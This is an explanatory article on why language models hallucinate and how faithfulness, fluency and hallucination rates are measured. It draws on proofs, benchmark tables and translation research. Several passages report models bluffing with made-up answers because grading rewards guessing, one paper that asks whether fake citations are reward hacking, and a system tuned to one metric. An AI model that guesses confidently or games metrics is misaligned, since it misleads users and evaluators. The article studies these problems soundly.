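Arbitrary facts are a special case of a more general result. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which a program must decide whether a piece of text is valid. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They then prove that:

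rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 0.001. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it would write that error with a probability above 0.001, but the error makes up only 0.0005 of the test. Each wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

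The model can also reject valid text, which means some real text falls below the threshold. A calibrated model must give the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in real text. Each valid text there can have a probability of at most 0.001, so if there are few of them, the remaining probability must go to errors.

A language model will sometimes produce errors that it can't distinguish from correct text. Misspellings follow patterns, so a good model recognises and avoids them. But if a person doesn't appear in the training data, no pattern distinguishes their birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so the model does little better than chance at judging whether a given date is right.

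A model can't learn a pattern it can't represent, however often the pattern appears in its training data. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern networks have trouble with letters for a related reason. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Asked ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

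Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that errors remain even when the text contains many such answers, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does. People who write obituaries know the date and state it, so a model that imitates obituaries will also state a date, whether or not it is correct.

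### What the proofs of inevitability cover

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is weaker than the title suggests, and Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program with a small database and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be miscalibrated because it would predict ordinary text very badly.

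A cautious assistant is thus miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, although people usually call an assistant "well-calibrated" if it admits doubt when it should. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a rough example of the change after pretraining. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterward.

Another group of proofs comes from the theory of computation. Some use a diagonal argument, which numbers all possible models and questions and defines the right answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number replies. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Others rely on the fact that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) observes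 that one such proof is more about the impossibility of exhaustive fact-checking than about how models generate text.

These proofs show that errors exist somewhere among infinitely many possible inputs, but not that anyone will encounter them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the diagonal argument and proves that hallucinations can still become vanishingly rare if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Both results can hold because a model can fail on infinitely many questions that people almost never ask.

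Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a system that answers yes-or-no questions with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and counts only a wrong "Yes" or "No" as a hallucination. A system that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, so Imamura asks how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

A formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies proves some sentences, refutes others, and leaves the rest undecided. No program can halt on every sentence while answering "Yes" to all the provable ones and "No" to all the refutable ones, even if it is allowed to abstain on the undecided ones. If such a program existed, the sentences it answered "Yes" to would form a computable set containing every provable sentence and no refutable one, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. A program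 could search for proofs and refutations and answer whenever it found one, but on an undecided sentence it would search forever instead of abstaining.

This limit on coverage is real but has little bearing on ordinary questions. It disappears in simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle settle every question. Imamura points out that the theorem is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a deployed model errs. The theorem also doesn't prevent a chatbot from saying that it doesn't know a fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

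### Familiar names and missing answers

To abstain, a model needs some signal that it lacks the answer. The explainer site Naru News, in *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), describes research by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on one of its models. A circuit, or group of connected parts of the network, pushed the model towards "I don't know" by default. The circuit stayed on unless a name was familiar, in which case a "known" signal switched it off and the model answered.

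The arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. The signal can still fire and switch off the default, and the model then makes up something plausible. On this account, the model is most likely to invent facts about moderately famous people, because it has usually seen enough about celebrities to answer correctly and it declines to answer about people it doesn't recognise. A computer scientist whose papers are widely known but whose dissertation is not would fall in between. This fits the three invented titles, although nobody has checked whether this circuit produced them.

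The finding also helps explain why a fluent answer is poor evidence of knowledge. The model can recognise a name without recalling the date, and still write a sentence that gives one. However, the evidence comes from one company's study of its own model, and other models may handle unknown names differently. Tests by Kim and colleagues give the finding some indirect support, because detectors that read a model's internal activity were comparatively good at identifying confabulations.

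### Tests that reward a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such behaviour partly to how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 10%, for example, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none.

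"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but an admission of doubt might still score below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess is still more likely to earn points than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

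Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured how abstaining when unsure affects a model's score under this kind of grading. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. In one condition, each model just answered. In the other, the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed, keeping the first answer if they did and abstaining if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are the share of correct answers minus the score with a one-point penalty for each error.

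| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the seven-point drop. The experiment also indicates that the models had usable evidence of when they didn't know the answer, since their two attempts often disagreed in those cases.

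*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to four older tests, none of which rewards abstention, and to training itself. When developers use the arithmetic questions of GSM8K for reinforcement learning, any response without the right number earns zero, so declining never earns a reward. The paper concedes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess has a fair chance of being right, than for open ones, where the model needs some idea of the answer. Reviewers have also found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and a model that sensibly declined to answer a faulty question would still score zero.

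Guessing undoubtedly maximises the score (Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial), but how far this explains the behaviour of real models is much less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. To separate them, it compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally bad at retrieving the answer in both, but an honest reply would look different, so missing knowledge alone could not explain a difference in behaviour.

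Two further facts suggest that grading is only part of the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below that of the older o4-mini, which answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, so OpenAI evidently doesn't judge models by accuracy alone. And when Kalai and colleagues told the four models in advance that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. The models may have learned to guess from earlier tests, or they may have misjudged their chances of being right, but the experiment doesn't show which.

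### Errors with the source in hand

None of the statistical arguments implies that a model must depart from a document in its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a program could in principle compare each draft with the source and discard unfaithful ones. They add that, for GPT-4, OpenAI reported a larger reduction in these errors than in errors made from memory. The errors that remain must come from how developers train models and how models use their input.

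Some false statements result from flaws in the training data. A summariser learns from sources paired with reference summaries, and the people who wrote the summaries sometimes added facts that weren't in the sources. Suppose the reference for the clinic text included "opposite the railway station". Training would then make that phrase more probable, although nothing in the source supports it. The model can learn from this that a summary of this kind usually gives a location, but not where other clinics are, so it will supply an unsupported location for the next clinic too. Ji and colleagues describe data sets with this flaw, such as one that pairs tables of facts from Wikipedia with the opening sentences of the articles, which often contain details missing from the tables.

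What a model learned in pretraining can also override its input, since pretraining involved far more text than any source. Lamba and colleagues cite a study in which models prompted in Arabic still suggested ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where the Arab setting, unlike most of the training text, called for something else. They also report that GPT-3, given incomplete clinical notes, invented fluent prescriptions. In that case the model filled a gap in the input with what usually comes next in a medical record, rather than contradicting the input.

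Long outputs create a further risk because they give the model more of its own text to follow instead of the source. A network uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each earlier token should influence the next one, and those earlier tokens include the model's own writing. With a 500-token source, a finished 50-token summary makes up 9% of the combined text, while a 1,500-token output makes up 75%. The model can still attend to the right sentence of the source, so the source's small share doesn't prove that the model is neglecting it. In an extreme case, Müller and colleagues' neural translation system sometimes all but ignored the German source text.

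Early mistakes can then shape what follows. When Kalai and colleagues asked Claude what "PGGB" stands for, it answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and went on to describe a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The expansion was wrong, but the stock exchange was a sensible thing to mention after it. Similarly, if a model summarizing a document wrongly writes that the clinic has 20 beds, a later sentence may explain why it needs so many.

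Some researchers conclude that writing one token at a time causes hallucination, because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala disagree, at least as a matter of statistics. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be expressed as probabilities for one token after another, so a model that writes this way could in principle avoid starting such a sentence, or retract it. They note, however, that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable when the training text contains few retractions. Published prose rarely retracts a statement midway, so a model that has learned to write like it will usually finish the sentence.

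## How faithfulness and fluency are measured

Evaluators usually score faithfulness in four steps, illustrated here with the earlier clinic example. The source is "The clinic opened in March 2019 with 12 beds. Dr Osei runs it." The output adds a location: "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019 opposite the railway station."

1. Split the output into claims. Here there are four: Dr Osei runs the clinic, it opened in March 2019, it opened with 12 beds, and it stands opposite the railway station.
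2. Look in the source for evidence on each claim. There is some for the first three and none for the location.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. It supports three of the four.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores the output in the last step. This output scores 75% if the evaluator reports the share of supported claims, but it fails if any unsupported claim makes the whole output a hallucination.

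Counting the outputs that contain any error penalizes long ones. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of five-claim summaries will contain an error, compared with about 18% of twenty-claim summaries. Averaging over claims instead rewards padding, which dilutes the errors. A model could add that the clinic has beds, that it has opened, that it opened in 2019 and that somebody runs it. The source supports all four additions, so the score rises from 75% to 88% even though the summary still contains the unsupported location.

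Mistakes in the earlier steps affect the score. If the split produces "It opened with 12 beds" without identifying "it", the claim may match a sentence about some other clinic. If the search misses the right passage, a supported claim counts as an invention, which is a real risk when the source is dozens of pages long.

### Automating the check

People can carry out all four steps, but slowly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They scored factuality separately from four other qualities, such as consistency over time. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A claim-by-claim check could pass such an answer, because a good source would support the rule and the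 check might not detect the missing caveat.

Benchmarks with thousands of outputs need software to score them. One option is an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the first text is the source and the second is the output, a contradiction corresponds to Ji and colleagues' intrinsic hallucination, and "neither" corresponds to their extrinsic hallucination.

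Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, uses a trained detector called HHEM for its leaderboard of summarisers. Each model summarises the same private set of articles, HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents the score to developers as a guide to how far they can trust an answer based on retrieved documents. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish summaries that contradict the article from those that add to it, and the cutoff treats a summary that scores 0.51 the same as one that scores 0.99.

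Question-answering checks use software to turn the output into questions, such as "How many beds did the clinic open with?" The software answers each question from the output and again from the source, then compares the answers. Answers of "20" and "12" reveal an error, and if a question about the location has no answer in the source, the source doesn't support that detail. The check covers only the questions the software generates, and it can mistake a difference in wording for a difference in fact.

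FActScore, a measure from 2023, applied the four steps to long answers. It split model-written biographies into short "atomic" facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. This penalised invented facts but not omissions, even of the subject's main achievement.

Many current benchmarks use a general-purpose language model with written instructions as the judge. Such a judge can follow a paraphrase better than older software, but its verdict depends on the material and instructions it is given. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs several document-based benchmarks. Three of them would treat an invented location quite differently.

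| Benchmark | What the judges check | Would they catch an invented location? |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | Each deliverable against its source documents, with zero credit for a material hallucination | Yes, if they consider it material |
| MLCR-AA (medical records) | Whether the answer is complete and contradicts nothing in the record | Perhaps not, since it contradicts nothing |
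| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | One written criterion at a time, without the source | Only if a criterion covers it |

The GDP.pdf judge never receives the source document. It can confirm that an answer contains the figure a criterion requires, but it cannot detect made-up claims elsewhere in the answer.

### Scoring fluency

Measures of fluency rely on likeness to ordinary text or on somebody's judgement. The cheapest is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probabilities it gives the tokens:

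perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to pₙ. In a textbook example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model has the text "So long and thanks for" and gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, then "the" a probability of 0.77. The perplexity of "all the" is therefore about 1.7, equivalent to choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Replacing "the" with "your", which has a probability of 0.17, raises the perplexity to about 3.7. "Thanks for all your" is just as good English, even though lower perplexity is supposed to be better.

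Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, with lower scores for more predictable text. Dull text can therefore score very well, even if it repeats one sentence over and over. Rare names tend to raise perplexity. If the source names Dr Osei, "Dr Smith runs the clinic" is unfaithful but would probably get a lower perplexity than "Dr Osei runs the clinic". In such a case, the measure itself creates a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness, regardless of how fluent a human reader would find the two sentences.

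Another approach compares the output with human-written text. The simplest version counts shared words. Suppose a human summary reads "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019". A version that wrongly says 20 beds shares 12 of its 13 words with it, or 92%. "Run by Dr Osei, the 12-bed clinic opened in March 2019" shares only eight of its 11 words, or 73%, so the false sentence scores higher than the true one. Word overlap mixes content with style and measures neither well. More elaborate methods compare whole collections of machine and human text, for example in the variety of their vocabulary. These methods can show that a model is repetitive, but they can't score an individual summary.

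Human raters avoid these problems if they don't see the source, as in the ARPA translation tests. But nearly everything modern models write would now get top marks on a five-point scale. Evaluators can instead show a judge two texts, ask which is better, and convert many such choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis has language models compare presentation separately from analytical quality. Presentation is broader than fluency because it includes how professional a whole document looks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were nearly tied in combined ratings, at 1,694 and 1,685. The separate ratings showed larger differences that the combined ones did not, with Fable 5.1 ahead on analysis (2,025 to 1,980) and behind on presentation (1,495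 to 1,572).

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The easiest way for a model to be faithful is to copy its source. If it returns the clinic source word for word, every claim is supported and the English is fine, so it gets full marks for both faithfulness and fluency. Neither score accounts for length, so a model would also get full marks for returning a forty-page report when the user asked for a paragraph.

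A model can also score well by saying very little, since a sentence like "The clinic opened" is fluent and entirely supported. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced with 1,719 examples, guards against this. Models answer requests about a supplied document. Judges first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining responses.

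As a safeguard, Vectara publishes each model's average summary length and its answer rate, the share of articles it summarised. In a copy of the leaderboard from August 2025 on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% and a consistency rate of 98.9%, but it answered for only 89.5% of the articles. The first two rates add up to 100%, so neither includes the articles it skipped. If those articles were the difficult ones, the 1.1% understates the model's tendency to hallucinate.

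Language-model judges create a further problem because they may reward polish. In AA-Briefcase, the judge that applies the pass-or-fail criteria receives the submission but not the files it cites, and is instructed to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". This is fair to honest submissions, since the judge can't open the files, but the judge could also pass an invented citation in the correct format or fail a clumsy reference to a real page.

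Evaluators can partly correct for these biases. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, which reduces the advantage of longer answers. For AA-Briefcase, it uses panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. A panel does less to correct a bias that all three judges share, such as favouring confident, tidy prose.

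### Do automatic judges agree with people?

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models with questions about the life of its author, Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm. Monperrus marked the false statements from personal knowledge, so the human judgments could hardly be wrong. When language models did the marking instead, the frontier models reached an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying the known hallucinations.

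F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of real errors that the judge finds, and precision, the share of the errors it flags that are real. A judge with 93% on both would score 0.93. That is good agreement, but it was measured on one person's biography with one person's labels. Judging whether a sentence faithfully condenses three paragraphs of a contract is harder than checking where somebody studied.

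The score also depends on how common errors are. The table shows how a hypothetical judge would perform on two sets of 1,000 summaries if it caught 90% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the faithful ones.

| Truly hallucinated | Caught | False alarms | Reported rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 46% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 2.9% | 0.46 |

The same judge, used in both rows, looks excellent on the half-and-half set but nearly triples the measured hallucination rate on the set with few errors. A validation score from a test with many errors is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the judge will be on a leaderboard where the best models make hardly any. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that counting expressions of doubt as hallucinations can also inflate the measured rate.

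Short factual answers are easier to grade, and polished wording has little influence on the result. For the closed-book test in *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because, of several candidates, it agreed best with manual grading. It compares each reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four labels. If the reference for the energy content of a type of coke is 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

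### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Even with perfect grading, "hallucination rate" has several meanings. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Its hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator divides the 10 wrong answers by. The last column gives the same rates for Claude Fable 5.1, using figures Artificial Analysis published in September 2026.

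| Wrong answers as a share of | Example | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 23.8% |
| Questions attempted | 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% | 25.5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 72.6% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions shows how often a user will get a falsehood. Dividing by the number of questions the model attempted shows how likely a given answer is to be wrong. Dividing by the number of questions it either got wrong or declined shows how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, which is closer to a measure of bluffing.

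AA-Omniscience uses the third. Jackson and colleagues define the rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and abstentions, and the current version keeps that formula. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of all questions correctly, so its rate of 72.6% doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of its answers were false.

The definition of hallucination rate is easy to get wrong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers over total answers, yet gives one model 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which can't both be shares of the same total. Artificial Analysis was slightly imprecise in September, when it described the 72.6% as the share of missed questions that Fable 5.1 attempted. That share is about 80% by its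 own figures. Partially correct answers presumably explain the difference, because they count as attempts but not as hallucinations.

This kind of rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to skip, it would have 70 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 33% even though it made no new errors. Something similar happened with Fable 5.1. Its rate was nine points higher than the 63.6% of its predecessor, Fable 5, but it gave fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions and about as many extra right ones.

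A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the better results, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Jackson and colleagues therefore rank models by a different score, 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. The model in the example scores 40. A model that never answered would score 0, enough to place fourth among the 36 models in the original test. They acknowledge this limitation but consider such cases rare in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

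A company may publish a hallucination rate without enough information to interpret it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the rate in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. It was 4.2% at first, fell to 2% in a version of the announcement later that afternoon, and was back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and settings. Variation of that size can halve a rate of 4%, though it hardly matters to a score of 60%.

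Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, chance would typically move a rate of 4.2% by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points with 10,000 items. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the difference between the two published figures was due to chance.

### Scores in late 2026

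Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under "Factuality and Truthfulness", but the two test different things. Vectara's leaderboard gives a model an article to summarize and checks the summary against the article. AA-Omniscience gives models no documents or tools, so it tests the facts they retained from training and whether they abstain when they should.

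Models have improved rapidly at recall. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67 at its highest effort setting, with 79% of the questions right. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12 of the 21% of questions it did not get right.

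Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, but they must give up some coverage to achieve this. Fable 5.2 took the top three places at different effort settings, the lowest with 64 points, so neither Gemini model scored more than 64. With so few errors, that means neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

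Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 scores higher under that rule. If Carbon's accuracy is close to that ceiling, Carbon would move ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. A lawyer or a doctor might well set the penalty much higher.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, which is also tiny. Small models can store few facts, so these low rates reflect frequent abstention far more than knowledge.

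The published scores for faithfulness to documents are from older models. In Vectara's August 2025 table, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.6%, just ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%. On the first FACTS Grounding leaderboard, in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led nine models with 83.6%. The same family of models seems to fail about once in 140 attempts on Vectara's benchmark and once in six on FACTS Grounding. The rates differ because a short news summary leaves far less room for error than a detailed answer about a long document, and because the two benchmarks judge responses differently.

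Google DeepMind later added tests of memory, web search and image understanding to FACTS. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Gemini 3 Pro led the combined ranking with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1 and GPT-5 at 61.8. These scores average four skills, so they can't be used to tell whether faithfulness to supplied documents has improved since 2024. Vectara has moved its leaderboard to a new set of articles, so its new results can't be compared directly with the 0.6%. First and second place in the old ranking differed by one summary in a thousand, and a detector that wrongly flagged a few more summaries from one model than from the other could have reversed their order.

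## When greater fluency costs faithfulness

People who speak of a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness may be making any of three claims:

- Even the best possible system could write more naturally only by conveying its source less accurately.
- Among several good outputs for the same source, the more fluent ones tend to be less accurate.
- As developers improve their systems, one quality falls while the other rises.

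One of these claims can be true while another is false. Car designers at the limit of current engineering, for example, have to give up some fuel economy to get more speed, yet a modern family car is both faster and more economical than one from the 1970s.

Most of the formal work is about translation, where researchers usually measure accuracy. An accurate translation adds nothing to the source and leaves nothing out, so accuracy combines faithfulness with coverage. A translation that omits part of the source is less accurate, even if it contains nothing false or unsupported.

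### The best possible translator

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue mathematically that accuracy and naturalness conflict at the limit. They judge naturalness for a system's whole output, not sentence by sentence. The output is perfectly natural if no reader could reliably tell it apart from a collection of texts that people originally wrote in that language. Naturalness, N, is minus the statistical distance between the two collections, so 0 is a perfect score and −2 is worse than −1. Accuracy is the average score on any measure that compares translations with the source, with human translations or with both. They then define:

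A(N) = the highest accuracy achievable by a system whose naturalness is at least N

A(N), the highest accuracy among systems with a naturalness of at least N, never rises as N rises, because raising N can only rule systems out. Suppose 1,000 systems have a naturalness of at least −2, and 300 of them also reach −1. The most accurate of the 300 is also one of the 1,000, so it can't be more accurate than the best of the 1,000.

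This step alone doesn't establish a trade-off. It would work equally well for accuracy and the number of commas, and it allows A(N) to stay flat. A(N) has to fall somewhere only if the most accurate system is less than perfectly natural. The English that this system writes depends on what it translates and from which language, so it would be perfectly natural only if its output happened to match the standard for natural English exactly. Flamich and colleagues assume that this standard doesn't depend on the source language. Otherwise, English would have one standard for translations from German and another for translations from Japanese. With a fixed standard, an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence. (They prove a related result for the case where human translations themselves set the standard, provided that a source can have more than one translation.)

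The argument shows that some trade-off almost always exists, but it could be tiny. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between Hungarian and Swahili. They also prove that, for many common measures of distance, each further gain in naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as an equal gain before it.

Translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" into English can force a choice between fluency and faithfulness. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics create a similar problem, because an English translator would need awkward paraphrases to convey every social relation they express.

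In the German example, the natural English translation leaves out a detail. "My teacher is nice" is fluent, and it is faithful in the sense that it adds nothing to the source. The example is good evidence that a translator may have to choose between natural wording and complete detail, but it isn't evidence that natural wording requires invention.

### Room to improve on both

A(N) describes the best possible systems. A system that falls short of it can, in principle, become more natural and more accurate at the same time.

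To see how far real systems fall short, Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve for English-to-German translation. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 candidate translations of each test sentence from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. They then repeatedly picked the best candidate for each sentence, varying the relative weight of accuracy and naturalness. The resulting curve sloped downward, as predicted. But they measured naturalness by perplexity, which favours predictable wording, so some of the slope may come from the measure.

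Every system in the competition fell below this curve, and the ones that human judges preferred were closest to it. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because picking the best candidate separately for each sentence places the curve too high.

Human ratings of the competition's entries showed a similar pattern. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the strongest, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. An entry from the translation company Unbabel came first on automatic measures, and Flamich and colleagues conclude that its developers had optimised it for one of them, an accuracy measure called Comet. Human judges scored it high on accuracy but lower on fluency, and preferred other systems overall.

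The negative relationship among the leaders is weaker evidence than it appears. If the leaders are the systems that no rival beats on both accuracy and fluency, then the more accurate of any two leaders must be less fluent, or it would beat the other on both. Any group chosen this way will show this negative relationship, even if its systems are far from a theoretical limit. The Unbabel result is more informative because it plausibly arises from developers optimising heavily for one measure and neglecting what that measure doesn't capture.

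### Several translations of one sentence

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, compared different translations of the same sentence. They start from a standard rule of probability, where x is the source and y is a translation:

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The left-hand side, log p(y|x), measures how probable the translation is given the source. The term log p(x|y) is the accuracy score, which is high if the original is easy to recover from the translation and low if the translation omits details. The term log p(y) is the fluency score, because ordinary sentences are more probable than odd ones. The term log p(x) is the same for every translation of a given sentence. All these logarithms are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

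Suppose a literal translation scores −10 for accuracy and −30 for fluency, while a freer one scores −18 and −22. The freer one is eight points more fluent but eight points less accurate, so both total −40. If log p(x) is −35, both have a log p(y|x) of −5, which makes them equally probable given the source.

The same is true of any set of translations that are about equally good by this standard. Their two scores add up to about the same total, so a higher score on one means a lower score on the other. With a bad translation, both scores can be improved at once. For example, one that scores −24 and −31 has a total of −55, and replacing it with either of the other two improves both scores.

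The pattern can reverse when researchers pool many sentences. Suppose the pair above translates a long sentence and a second pair translates a short one.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sentence, literal | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| Long sentence, free | −18 | −22 | −40 |
| Short sentence, literal | −4 | −14 | −18 |
| Short sentence, free | −8 | −10 | −18 |

For each sentence, the more accurate translation is less fluent, but across all four rows the correlation between accuracy and fluency is about +0.46. The short sentence scores better on both because a shorter text has a higher probability, and this difference outweighs the trade-off within each pair. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, helps explain why some translation researchers had reported that accuracy and fluency rise together while others argued that translators must choose between them.

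Lim and colleagues found the reversal in three real collections of translations, one of them machine-translated. They calculated the probabilities with NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. For most source sentences, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated across the sentence's translations, but across each whole collection the correlation was positive, between 0.63 and 0.69.

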